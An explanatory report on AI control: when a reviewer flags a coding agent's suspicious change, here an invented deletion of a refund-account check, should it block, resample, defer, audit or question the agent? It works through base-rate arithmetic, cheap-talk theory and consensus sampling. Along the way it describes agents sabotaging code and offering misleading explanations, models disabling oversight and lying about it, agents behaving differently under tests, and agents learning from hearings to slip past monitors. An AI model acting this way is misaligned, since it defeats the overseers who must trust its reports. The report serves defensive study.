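# Acting on suspicious AI actions without hearing the agent

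## What it means to act on suspicion without asking the agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or sending messages, to complete a task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) singles out this ability to act as the difference between agents and earlier generative models. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but a bad action changes something in the world as soon as the agent takes it. Companies that run agents therefore often assign a reviewer, either a second system or a person, to watch the agents' actions and flag any that are suspicious enough to need a response.

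A manager who finds an odd payment in the books will usually ask the clerk about it. In the common responses to a flagged AI action, the reviewer replaces the action, passes it on, stops it or looks into it later, without ever asking the agent what it was doing. Whether skipping that question is sensible or wastes good evidence depends on how the responses work, how truthful agents' explanations are, and what the downsides of listening are.

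### A suspicious change to a payment system

In an invented case, a coding agent maintains an online shop's payment software. Customers complain that refunds fail when the card they paid with has expired, and a programmer asks the agent to fix this. The agent submits forty lines of code. Most do what the programmer wanted, but three delete a check that compared the account receiving a refund with the account that made the payment. The change may be innocent, since a customer whose card has expired may need the money sent somewhere else, and the old check would stop that. Or the agent may have opened a gap that lets anyone who knows about it send refunds to their own account. The code is the same either way, and the reviewer flags it.

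The code's location makes this case awkward. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* ranks agents' actions partly by their stakes and by how easily someone can undo them. It counts the power to alter critical code as high stakes and financial transactions as irreversible. The shop loses nothing by discarding the forty lines while they await approval, but money that has left through them is harder to recover, so when the reviewer steps in matters a good deal.

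The reviewer could resample, which means discarding or setting aside the agent's answer and drawing another from the same model. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce different code the second time. If the new version repairs the refunds and keeps some control over where the money goes, the programmer can use it without anyone having to settle what the first version was for.

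Deferral means handing the step to a person or to another system. That would normally be a trusted system, which the company relies on to be safe, usually because it is simpler or less capable. Here a weaker coding model might write the repair from scratch, more slowly and perhaps less well, or a human programmer might take over.

When blocking, the reviewer rejects the change without replacing it. This keeps the check but leaves the original fault, so customers with expired cards still wait for their money until someone finds another way to help them.

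An audit is a closer examination of an action, usually after the agent has taken it. The change goes live, refunds start to work, and an engineer reads the code line by line on Thursday. The shop benefits from the repair at once but carries the risk until Thursday, so auditing afterward makes sense only if little can go wrong before then or if the shop can fix whatever does.

Companies combine and vary these responses. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, who then looks more closely and may let the model continue if the alarm was false. Broader surveys of practice list similar responses. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers who spot risky behaviour can log it, filter or modify harmful content, flag abnormal activity, and trigger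 failsafes or human overrides. Casper and Mindermann describe a scheme with three responses (stop, escalate to a human, or retry with a revised plan) and another, from IBM, that escalates from slowing an agent's tool use to shutting the agent off permanently. None of these lists includes asking the agent a question.

A reviewer who wants to ask the agent about an action can hold a hearing, which gives the agent a chance to explain the action before or after the reviewer responds to it. A hearing in which the reviewer asks questions is an interrogation. If asked why it deleted the account check, the agent might answer that another part of the software, which the reviewer had not opened, already runs the same check on every refund. An engineer could confirm or refute that in a few minutes. The agent might instead answer that the check was making the refunds fail, which would be true whether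 or not the deletion was innocent.

### Why the agent's word is in doubt

An untrusted agent is one that is capable enough to be useful but whose good intentions nobody has established. The label describes the company's evidence about the agent, so an untrusted agent may be entirely well behaved. The company may have no good way to find out.

Part of the difficulty comes from how developers train these systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that training is so complex that developers cannot fully predict or control how a model will behave, and that a model can end up misaligned, with goals that conflict with what its developers intended. Sometimes developers reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. For example, a coding agent rewarded for code that passes tests might learn to pass them by any means that works. In other cases, the reward is right but the model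 still learns the wrong goal. The report describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the original spot.

Testing is the normal way to settle doubts of this kind, but good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence when the system can tell the test from real use. Models now regularly recognise when a prompt is part of an evaluation, and in some experiments they have behaved differently when they did. An agent can also be dangerous regardless of its own goals, because outsiders can hide instructions in a web page or database that it reads while working, and it may follow them. In the payment case, a line planted in a customer's complaint might be enough.

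The value of a hearing depends on why the agent acted, because the explanation comes from the same source as the action. If the agent deleted the check for a good reason or by an honest mistake, its account will probably help the reviewer. If it deleted the check to pursue a goal the company would reject, that goal also gives it a reason to give an innocent-sounding account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites laboratory work in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it when confronted. Because the instruction was extreme, the result shows that models can do this but provides little evidence of how often an agent would do it in ordinary work.

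A less dramatic experiment in the same report may matter more in practice. Training on human feedback about their answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were correct, but no better at being correct. If people reward explanations that persuade them, agents will learn to persuade, whether or not they have anything to hide. A model can also misdescribe itself without any plan to mislead. Casper and Mindermann cite studies in which language models gave a logical argument as the reason for an answer they had actually taken from a hint they should not have used.

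Acting on suspicion without asking the agent does not require the reviewer to refuse to listen. Casper and Mindermann advise companies to build interfaces that make an agent's plans and intermediate reasoning comprehensible to reviewers. They also say that the monitoring used to detect an agent drifting from its approved behaviour must run independently of the agent and not rely on its own reporting. These recommendations are compatible if an explanation can help a reviewer understand an action but is not enough on its own to clear it. How much more weight the explanation deserves depends on whether anything the agent might say would change the reviewer's decision.

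The field of AI control studies how to get useful work out of untrusted agents while using responses like these. The rest of this report describes the field's experiments only in general terms, and takes its detail from safety engineering, statistics, decision theory, law, and research on honesty and on how judges weigh advice.

### Safety, usefulness and the arithmetic of flags

Safety here means keeping the agent's harmful actions from taking effect. Usefulness is how much of the agent's good work gets through the safeguards. A company can achieve complete safety by blocking every action, but then the agent does no useful work. Bengio and colleagues describe a trade-off between safety and usefulness when developers limit what a model learns in training. A reviewer faces a similar trade-off with each flagged action, though how steep it is in practice has to be measured.

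A reviewer can raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless action, which reduces usefulness, or miss a harmful action and allow it through, which reduces safety. If the reviewer gives each action a suspicion score and flags every score above some threshold, the company can lower the threshold to catch more harmful actions, but the reviewer will also flag more harmless ones. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, makes this point about software that watches computer networks for break-ins, noting that a detector that treats every event as an intrusion will find all the intrusions but also flag every harmless event.

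How often a flag is right depends at least as much on how rare harmful actions are as on how good the reviewer is. People tend to think only about the reviewer, and so misjudge how often flags are right. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a fairly good reviewer flags 90% of the harmful actions and only 5% of the harmless ones. The reviewer would flag 90 harmful actions and 495 harmless ones, so only about 15% of its flags would be right.

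| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 (misses) | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 (false alarms) | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 flagged actions, 90 are harmful, which is 15.4%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same figure:

P(harmful | flag) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.154

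A harmful action is 18 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless one (90% against 5%), so a flag raises the odds of harm from 1:99 to 18:99, or a probability of about 15%. With these numbers, the deleted account check is still more likely than not to be innocent, even though it was flagged.

Catching more of the harmful actions would do little to raise the share of flags that are right. If the reviewer caught all 100, the share would rise only to 16.8%. If it still caught 90 but flagged 1% of harmless actions instead of 5%, the share would rise to 47.6%. (Both figures are illustrative and rest on the same assumptions as before.) Axelsson reached the same conclusion for a small computer site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves a trace in about ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion could flag only one in 100,000 harmless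 records if two thirds of its alarms were to be genuine. Axelsson acknowledged that his inputs were assumptions, but the conclusion holds as long as intrusions are rare.

False alarms can also lead the people who answer them to stop checking. Axelsson thought that a security officer who met mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all of them, even with enough time to investigate each one. He offered no experiment to support this, but companies that run agents now report something similar. Casper and Mindermann cite Anthropic and Perplexity, which both told a US government consultation that users who see many approval requests begin to approve them without looking. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is costly because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

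This arithmetic fits an untrusted agent less well than a computer network, for two reasons. On a network, intruders and ordinary users are different people, but a single model may have produced all 10,000 actions. If the company proved that one of them was deliberate sabotage, it would have reason to reconsider the other 9,999 and could no longer safely assume the 1% it started from. The 90% is also suspect, because the company will have measured it in tests, and an agent that can recognise tests may do its harm where the reviewer is weaker.

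Still, we can use the calculation to compare the responses. If the reviewer blocks everything it flags, the company loses 495 pieces of good work, 5% of the agent's total good work, and 10 harmful actions still get through. Deferral sends 585 actions to a slower or less capable substitute. Auditing after the fact preserves the good work, but 90 flagged harmful actions take effect before anyone reads them. Resampling loses little if the second answer is sound, but we can't tell from the calculation whether it would be. A reviewer who asked the agent about every flagged action would hold 585 hearings, 495 of them about harmless actions. The agent could clear up many of those with a true sentence or two. In the other 90, it might give an equally plausible explanation, and a reviewer who accepted every plausible explanation would let through much of the harm it had flagged.

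## When an explanation would change the decision

There is a simple argument for holding all 585 hearings to clear up the 495 false alarms, even if that sounds like a lot of work. Reviewers can ignore an explanation and do what they would have done without it. If asking takes no time or effort, they can't expect to end up worse off, and they gain whenever an answer rightly changes their minds. Anyone who would refuse to hear the agent has to explain where this argument goes wrong.

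### Why free information cannot hurt an ideal reviewer

The statistician David Blackwell made this argument exact in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). He used "experiment" to mean any observation whose likely results depend on a fact the decision-maker doesn't know. In the payment case, the unknown fact is whether the deletion is harmful. The reviewer could observe the forty lines of code alone, or the code together with the agent's explanation. Any policy for acting on these observations has two expected losses, one for harmful changes and one for harmless ones. Blackwell adopted a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which one experiment is more informative than another if every pair of expected losses achievable with the second is also achievable with the first, for any set of choices and any losses attached to them.

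Blackwell proved that one experiment is at least as informative as another if someone could reproduce the second's results from the first's by discarding detail or adding noise. A reviewer who has both the code and the explanation can discard the explanation and still have the code, so the two together are at least as informative as the code alone. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives the economic version, in which every decision-maker who follows Bayes' theorem can expect to do at least as well with the more informative signal.

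The result doesn't depend on knowing how often the agent does harm, which nobody knows about an untrusted agent. Blackwell showed that the more informative experiment is also at least as good for someone who ignores probabilities and wants only to keep the worst possible expected loss small. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) develops a related ranking for a decision-maker who sees how often each signal occurs and prepares for the worst underlying distribution that fits those frequencies. But this decision-maker still knows the experiment itself, meaning how likely each signal is in each state of the world. For a hearing, that would include how often a saboteur would offer a given excuse, which a company is unlikely to know.

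The theorem depends on three conditions that can fail in practice, and each failure is a reason to refuse a hearing. One condition is that the extra observation takes no time or resources. But a hearing takes computing time and often a person's attention, and customers with expired cards wait for their refunds while an engineer follows up the agent's answer.

Another condition is that observing does not change what is observed. Testing a sample of bolts does not change how strong the bolts are. But a reviewer who asks the agent why the account check is missing reveals that someone noticed three lines out of forty, and an agent with bad intentions could use that knowledge later. An agent that expects a hearing may also choose its actions with the hearing in mind.

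The theorem also describes losses that a decision-maker can achieve only by giving every explanation exactly the weight it deserves. A reviewer who gives fluent explanations too much weight may do worse than one who never hears them. In the payment case, such a reviewer might approve the deletion because the agent described the refund problem clearly, even though the description had no bearing on whether the deletion was safe.

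Even a hearing that meets all three conditions is worthless if no answer could change what the reviewer does. Suppose that blocking a harmless action does 2 units of damage and allowing a harmful one does 100. The reviewer should then allow an action only if the probability that it is harmful is below 2/102, or about 2%. A flag with the error rates used earlier leaves that probability at 15.4%. To bring it down to 2%, the reviewer needs an explanation that is about nine times as likely to come with a harmless action as with a harmful one, a standard that many true and relevant remarks would not meet.

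### Statements that nobody can check

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The receiver knows what the sender wants and allows for it. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour, the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and in effect reports only which range the truth falls in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem is correct and they supplied a sound proof.

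An example shows why the message has to be vague. Suppose a code change needs between zero and ten hours of checking, with every amount equally likely, and only the agent knows how many. The reviewer wants to spend exactly the hours needed. The agent wants its work released sooner, so it would like the reviewer to spend one hour less. For each of them, the loss grows with the square of the difference between the hours spent and the hours they want spent.

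If the reviewer believed exact figures, the agent would understate every figure by an hour, so the reviewer can't take them at face value. The agent can still be honest if it says only whether the change needs more or less than seven hours. The reviewer then spends the average for the range it hears, which is 3.5 hours for "less" and 8.5 for "more". An agent whose change needs exactly seven hours would like the reviewer to spend six, which is halfway between 3.5 and 8.5, so either message suits it equally. It prefers to say "less" when the change needs under seven hours and "more" when it needs over seven, so it tells the truth in both cases.

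The further apart the two sides' wishes are, the less the agent can usefully tell the reviewer. If the agent wanted only half an hour less checking than the reviewer did, its message could distinguish three ranges. If it wanted two and a half hours less, it could not credibly distinguish even two, and the reviewer would learn nothing. Crawford and Sobel prove more generally that, under some further assumptions and if the two sides settle on the most informative equilibrium, the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more alike.

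According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), when sender and receiver want the same thing, an equilibrium exists in which the sender reveals everything. When one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, every equilibrium gives both sides the same payoff as babbling, in which the messages carry no information. This second result, according to the lecture, doesn't extend to every case in which the two sides merely rank the outcomes in opposite orders. Conflict over the outcome therefore makes talk more likely to be useless but doesn't prove that it is.

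A reviewer facing an untrusted agent doesn't know which of these cases applies. If the coding agent meant well but misunderstood the refund system, it shares the shop's interest in finding the mistake, and a plain question might reveal it. But a saboteur and a well-meaning agent whose change is sound both want the reviewer to approve the change, so both have reason to say that the deletion is safe. If both say so, the statement can't help the reviewer tell them apart.

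This strategic theory assumes that the speaker chooses its words to get what it wants. A language model might admit to something damaging that a calculating speaker would hide, or give a false account with nothing to gain from it. How often models do either is an empirical question. The theory gives the reviewer a reason not to count an unverifiable reassurance in the agent's favour unless there is evidence that guilty agents seldom offer one.

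### Statements that the reviewer can check

Explanations are much more useful when the speaker can withhold facts but can't misstate them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places this verifiable disclosure at one end of a continuum, with cheap talk at the other. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed it using a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more commission the more the buyer buys. The salesman may report or conceal any of the data and be as vague as he likes, but he can't say anything false, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law punishes false advertising.

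Milgrom proved that the salesman ends up disclosing everything relevant to the purchase. The salesman can always tell the whole truth, so he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the whole truth would. A buyer who understands how the salesman behaves holds opinions that are right on average. Since no report leaves the buyer's opinion too low, none can leave it too high, or the average would be too high. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls extreme skepticism and assumes that anything the salesman leaves out is bad news, so the salesman gains nothing by leaving things out.

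In the same paper, Milgrom notes that the game has another equilibrium, in which the buyer decides to ignore whatever the salesman says and the salesman therefore says nothing useful. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Milgrom sets this equilibrium aside as unnatural, because a buyer given precise and relevant facts would have no good reason to disregard them. A company that refuses all hearings is like the buyer who ignores the salesman, and Milgrom's objection applies to it whenever the agent could have offered something precise that an engineer could confirm.

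In the payment case, the agent could have answered that another part of the software already runs the same check on every refund. The reviewer should then ask for the file and line so an engineer can see whether the check exists and works. The agent's motives hardly affect what the engineer finds. The engineer could search for a second check without asking the agent, but knowing where to look saves time, especially in a large codebase.

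The agent's other possible answer is that the old check was making the refunds fail. An engineer could also confirm this, but it is what Milgrom calls a neutral signal. It is equally likely to be true whether or not the agent meant harm, so it gives a reviewer no reason to change their beliefs about the agent's intent. A reviewer should therefore ask both whether a statement is true and whether it would still be true if the agent had meant harm.

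An evasive answer can be informative too. If the reviewer asks what now stops refunds from going to the wrong account, and the agent replies only that refunds work again, the reviewer has some reason for suspicion, since an agent that knew of a second check would probably have named it. This inference is weaker the less the reviewer knows about what the agent knows. Milgrom's model lets the buyer verify even the claim "I have reported everything I know," which he acknowledges is an extreme assumption. He suggests, but doesn't pursue, a version in which the buyer can't tell how much data the salesman has. A coding agent may have deleted the check without looking for another one, and its silence would then be evidence of carelessness. A log of the files it opened would help the reviewer tell carelessness from evasion.

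Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable facts that fit, and the buyer assumes that every fact left out is no better than the worst one reported. This is closer to the situation of reviewers, who are usually short of time. If an engineer can check three claims about the forty lines, the engineer should expect the agent to offer its three best, so confirming them is weaker evidence about the other lines than confirming three claims the engineer picked at random. The engineer can avoid some of this selection by choosing the questions, starting with the three deleted lines.

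### What hearings encourage

Even accurate hearings can be a bad policy if they give agents a reason to put effort into winning them. Milgrom and Roberts (1988), in *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations*, studied the same problem among employees. The people who know most about a decision often have a stake in it, which gives them a reason to slant what they tell the boss. The organisation then makes worse decisions, and its members spend working time on lobbying. Milgrom and Roberts don't regard all of this as waste, since attempts at influence can also benefit the organisation.

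They give three ways to discourage excessive lobbying. An organisation can limit access to decision-makers, change its criteria to favour those who do productive work well, or pay people to spend their effort as it wants. They argue that an efficient organisation uses payment only after adjusting who takes part in decisions and how it makes them. For the shop, limiting access might mean holding no hearings, or allowing a single written answer with no chance to argue. Changing the criteria might mean approving a change based only on what an engineer has confirmed. The nearest thing to payment would be training the agent to give truthful accounts. It is less clear that this should come last for an AI system, since a training reward is not a wage the company has to pay.

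Lobbying can take up an employee's afternoon, but an AI agent can write a long defence in seconds. The larger worry with agents, as with human feedback on answers, is that they will learn to persuade. Hearings would give them the feedback they need to learn this if the company used the results in training.

In *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, Milgrom (1988) argues that organisations should limit managers' discretion most where a decision matters a great deal to employees but makes little difference to the organisation. By the same reasoning, a reviewer might apply a fixed rule to minor flags, such as an agent's choice between two equally good layouts. The reviewer would then hear the agent only when the company has much to gain from a right answer, as it could with the deleted account check.

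Refusing hearings also has a disadvantage. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) argue in *Bargaining, influence costs, and organization* that a central authority with the power to make efficient interventions can also make inefficient ones. People who would gain from an inefficient intervention will try to bring it about, and others will spend resources trying to stop them. The organisation can restrict the authority, but it then loses some good interventions. A reviewer who may lift a block after a hearing has this kind of authority. Removing it means that a persuasive excuse earns the agent nothing, but it also leaves the shop's customers without their refund repair when the agent had a good reason for the deletion.

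### The value of a hearing

Whether the gains from hearings exceed these costs depends on a few quantities, which a short formula brings together. For each flagged action, the net value of a hearing is

V = (1 − p)eB − pwM − c

where p is the chance that a flagged action is harmful, e is the share of harmless flagged actions that the hearing clears, and w is the share of harmful ones that it wrongly clears. B is the cost of blocking a piece of good work, M is the cost of a miss, and c is the cost of asking. The comparison is with blocking every flagged action. The first term is the good work that hearings rescue, and the second is the harm they let through.

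If a hearing ends in a decision to clear an action or not, two rates are enough to describe how well it separates harmful actions from harmless ones. It clears harmless actions at rate e and harmful ones at rate w, so its error rates are 1 − e for harmless actions and w for harmful ones. This fits a result in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) that when there are only two possible states of the world, comparisons between experiments can be described in terms of the two kinds of error.

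As an illustration, take the 585 flags from earlier, of which 90 were on harmful actions and 495 on harmless ones. Let B be 2 and M be 100, and suppose that hearings clear 60% of the harmless actions and that holding them adds no loss. Hearings then rescue 297 harmless actions, which saves 594. Wrongly clearing a share w of the harmful actions adds a loss of 9,000w, so hearings reduce the total loss only if w is below 594/9,000, or 6.6%. The reviewer could wrongly clear five of the 90 harmful actions, for a loss of 500, and hearings would still be worthwhile, but a sixth would raise the loss to 600, which is more than hearings save.

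The 6.6% limit restates the earlier requirement that an explanation be about nine times as likely to come with a harmless action as with a harmful one, since 60% divided by 6.6% is about nine. If the agent's statements were equally common with harmful and harmless actions, and the reviewer still accepted them 60% of the time, w would also be 60%. The hearings would still prevent 594 in losses but would cause 5,400. An ideal reviewer would avoid that loss by recognising that the statements were worthless and continuing to block. The formula can give a large negative value only because it describes reviewers who act on what they hear.

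Rearranging the formula gives the limit on w for any other set of costs:

w < [(1 − p)eB − c] / pM

The illustrative figures below change one assumption at a time and leave the rest as they were.

| Change in assumption | Hearings pay if w is below |
|---|---|
| None (B = 2, M = 100, e = 60%, c = 0) | 6.6% |
| Blocking good work costs 10 | 33% |
| A miss costs 20 | 33% |
| A miss costs 1,000 | 0.66% |
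| Hearings clear 30% of harmless flagged actions | 3.3% |
| Each hearing costs 0.6 | 2.7% |
| The reviewer flags 1% of harmless actions, down from 5% | 1.3% |

Making a block five times as harmful has the same effect as making a miss one-fifth as harmful, because only the ratio of B to M matters when hearings have no downside. A company should therefore be more willing to hear the agent about changes that it can easily reverse, and about urgent work that a block would delay. The payment change is urgent, which favors a hearing, but hard to reverse, which favors acting without one.

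The last row shows that a better reviewer has less use for hearings. When the reviewer raises fewer false alarms, there is less good work for hearings to rescue, but agents could still talk the reviewer into allowing the same number of harmful actions. With the original figures, even if no agent ever fools the reviewer, each hearing saves only a little over 1 unit on average, about half the loss from blocking one piece of good work. If the burden of asking is greater than that, hearings do more harm than good.

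If B were above about 18, with the other figures unchanged, the company would lose less by allowing every flagged action than by blocking them all, so it should compare hearings with allowing everything. If the reviewer can replace a flagged action with something nearly as good, the company loses only the difference in value between the two, so B and the permitted value of w are both small.

The formula also treats the agent's behaviour as fixed, so it leaves out the effect of what the agent learns from being questioned. Suppose the reviewer is never fooled in a hearing, so that w is zero and the hearings save the full 594. If what the agent learns helps six more of its 100 harmful actions escape a flag, those misses add 600 in losses, and the company would have done better not to question the agent. This concern is stronger if the agent remembers its hearings, or if the company trains it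 on them, than if it starts every task afresh.

Measuring w is also hard. To be 95% confident that it is below 6.6%, a company would need to hold at least 44 independent test hearings about harmful actions without the agent fooling the reviewer once. For a limit of 0.66%, it would need more than 450. (Both figures are illustrative and assume that the agent argues as well in tests as in real hearings.) A company can lower w without measuring it precisely by clearing an action only when an engineer has confirmed a fact that would probably be false if the action were harmful. Under that rule, the reviewer could reject the agent's general assurances about the refund code and still approve the change once an engineer had found the second account check and seen it stop a bad refund.

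## Drawing another answer from the same model

Resampling lets a reviewer respond to a flag without judging any explanation. In the payment case, asking the same model for a second repair works if that repair is unlikely to share the first one's fault. The reviewer may also learn something about the first repair by comparing the two.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At temperature zero, the software should always take the most probable token, while higher temperatures make less probable tokens more likely to be drawn. A single different token can change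 everything after it, because the model calculates each new set of probabilities from the text so far. For example, if one repair begins by looking up the customer's other cards, the lines that follow will probably use them.

Answers can vary even at temperature zero. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) traces much of the variation to the way servers group requests from several users into batches, following He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). The size of a batch can affect the order in which the server adds numbers, so an answer may depend on how many other people are using the service.

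*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these variations on several processors and found that they mattered for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 but made almost no difference near 0 or 1. Random draws also rarely change the answer when the model strongly favors one option. If the model gives a 99% probability to deleting the account check, about 99 of every 100 repairs will delete it.

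### Replacing the flagged answer

The benefit of resampling is easiest to see if harm is purely a matter of luck. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of acting harmfully on every task, and its answers to the same task are independent. If the first answer is flagged, the chance that it is harmful rises to 15.4%, but the chance that a second answer is harmful is still 1%. If the reviewer replaced all 585 flagged actions from the earlier example without checking the replacements, about six replacements would be harmful, compared with 90 of the originals.

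An agent would also do harm 1% of the time if it always did harm on one task in a hundred and never on the others. The flags would be just as accurate, but resampling would prevent none of the 90 harmful actions because the model would repeat them.

Most agents probably fall somewhere between. Let r be the chance that the second answer is harmful if the first one was. To keep the overall rate at 1%, the chance that a harmful answer follows a harmless one must be 0.01(1 − r)/0.99. The expected number of harmful replacements is then

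90r + 495 × 0.01(1 − r)/0.99 = 5 + 85r

| Chance that harm repeats (r) | Harmful replacements out of 585 |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent draws) | 6 |
| 10% | 14 |
| 50% | 48 |
| 100% (same answer every time) | 90 |

With the earlier costs of 2 for blocking good work and 100 for a miss, blocking all 585 actions costs 990. Unchecked replacements cost 100(5 + 85r), so they are better than blocking only if r is below about 5.8%. (These figures are illustrative and assume that a harmless replacement is as useful as the original.)

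Research on factual errors suggests that repetition can be far more common than that. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of open models, each made up of a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and a model with further training to follow instructions. The researchers took the errors the instruction-trained models had made with high confidence and drew ten more answers to each question. In 68.4% of cases, the model kept giving the same false answer. The share would probably be lower for less confident errors, and a wrong answer to a trivia question is not a harmful action. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that draws are independent.

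Reviewers can guard against a harmful replacement by checking it as strictly as the original. If the model repeats itself, the reviewer flags the answer again, and resampling becomes a slow way of blocking. But if the agent does harm in a different form each time, every draw is another chance for the reviewer to miss it. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent always does harm on a certain task and the reviewer independently catches each attempt with 90% probability. The chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through is then about 65% (1 − 0.9^10). A reviewer who redraws therefore needs a limit on the number of tries.

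Drawing until something passes is a simple case of rejection sampling, a statistical method for turning draws from one distribution into draws from another. For example, someone can get a random number from one to five by rolling a six-sided die and ignoring the sixes. To make fives half as common as the other numbers, they can toss a coin after every five and keep the five only if the coin lands heads. In general, the method keeps each candidate with a probability proportional to how often it should appear divided by how often the draws produce it. When a reviewer discards flagged answers, what remains is the model's usual answers minus those the reviewer can recognise as suspicious, which still includes harmful answers that look harmless.

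### Consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) uses rejection sampling to deal with harm that nobody can recognise, such as a security flaw hidden in long code. Its algorithm compares how likely several models are to give an answer, without inspecting the answer's content. The reasoning is that an answer is safer if several models could easily have produced it.

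The company supplies a set of models and chooses two numbers. The first, s, is how many of the models it believes to be safe, although it need not know which. The second, R, is the maximum number of rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. The algorithm picks a model at random and draws a candidate answer from it.
2. Every model calculates the probability that it would have produced exactly that answer.
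3. The algorithm divides the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all of them. The result is the acceptance probability.
4. The algorithm returns the candidate with that probability, or else starts another round. If all R rounds fail, it abstains, which means that it returns no answer.

In an illustrative version of the payment case, each of three models can write one of two sound repairs or delete the account check. The company believes two of the models are safe, so s is 2. Models 1 and 2 are in fact safe, and Model 3 is very likely to delete the check.

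| Candidate | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of two smallest | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.250 | 0.367 | 68% |
| Repair B | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.360 | 68% |
| Deletion | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.010 | 0.273 | 3.7% |

If the shop picked a model at random and used its answer, it would get the deletion 27.3% of the time. In one round of consensus sampling, the chance is 27.3% times 3.7%, or 1%, the same as for the safe models. Model 3 can't raise that chance by favouring the deletion even more, because its probability is not one of the two smallest.

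The safety guarantee follows from the same multiplication. The chance of drawing an answer is the average of all the models' probabilities for it. Multiplying by the acceptance probability leaves the average of the s smallest, which can't be more than the average for any group of s models, including the s safest. Over R rounds, the chance of an unsafe answer is therefore at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. With four rounds, the limit in the example is 4%, and the actual chance is 1.9%. The guarantee holds for any set of answers that someone might consider unsafe, so the company doesn't have to define harm in advance.

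The abstention rate is exactly (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the chance that a round returns an answer and R is the number of rounds. In the example, Z is 0.250 + 0.245 + 0.010, or 0.505, so the algorithm abstains 49.5% of the time with one round and 6% with four. Extra rounds make an answer more likely but weaken the guarantee. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method can lower either the abstention rate or the worst-case risk without raising the other.

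The guarantee means little unless at least s of the models are safe, with a risk well below 1/R. To put a useful limit on abstention, the company also needs most of the models to be safe and to overlap, meaning that they give substantial probability to the same answers. Kalai and colleagues give an example with three models, two of which are safe and have an overlap of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The abstention rate is then at most 0.9^R. This upper bound is 35% after ten rounds and falls below 10% only after 22, when the limit on risk is 22 times the safe models' average risk.

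Overlap can be tiny for long answers. Two safe models might both write good repairs but almost never write the same forty lines. For example, if they overlapped by 80% on each line independently, their overlap on all forty would be about 0.01%. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect more overlap on yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified answers. A shop could more realistically use consensus sampling to decide whether a repair should keep the account check than to write the repair.

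Their main test used 30 requests for pictures and three image sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would have returned a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. With so few requests, the true rate of unsafe pictures could still be as high as 12%. The test, which the researchers call a sanity check, was also easy because both ordinary sources were the same image model and the third gave its own pictures a probability of one.

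A company can't get the same protection from several copies of one agent. The copies would all give the same probability to any candidate, so the algorithm would always accept the first answer. Models from different developers may not be different enough either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors. These findings concern mistakes rather than sabotage, though a mistake in a payment system can also be harmful.

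### Consensus sampling without abstention

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always returns an answer. It runs the same rounds but keeps a record of the candidates it rejects. If every round fails, it selects up to s rejected candidates with the highest acceptance probabilities. It scores each one by adding up the highest probabilities the models gave it, counting as many probabilities as there are models the company believes to be unsafe. It returns the candidate with the highest score.

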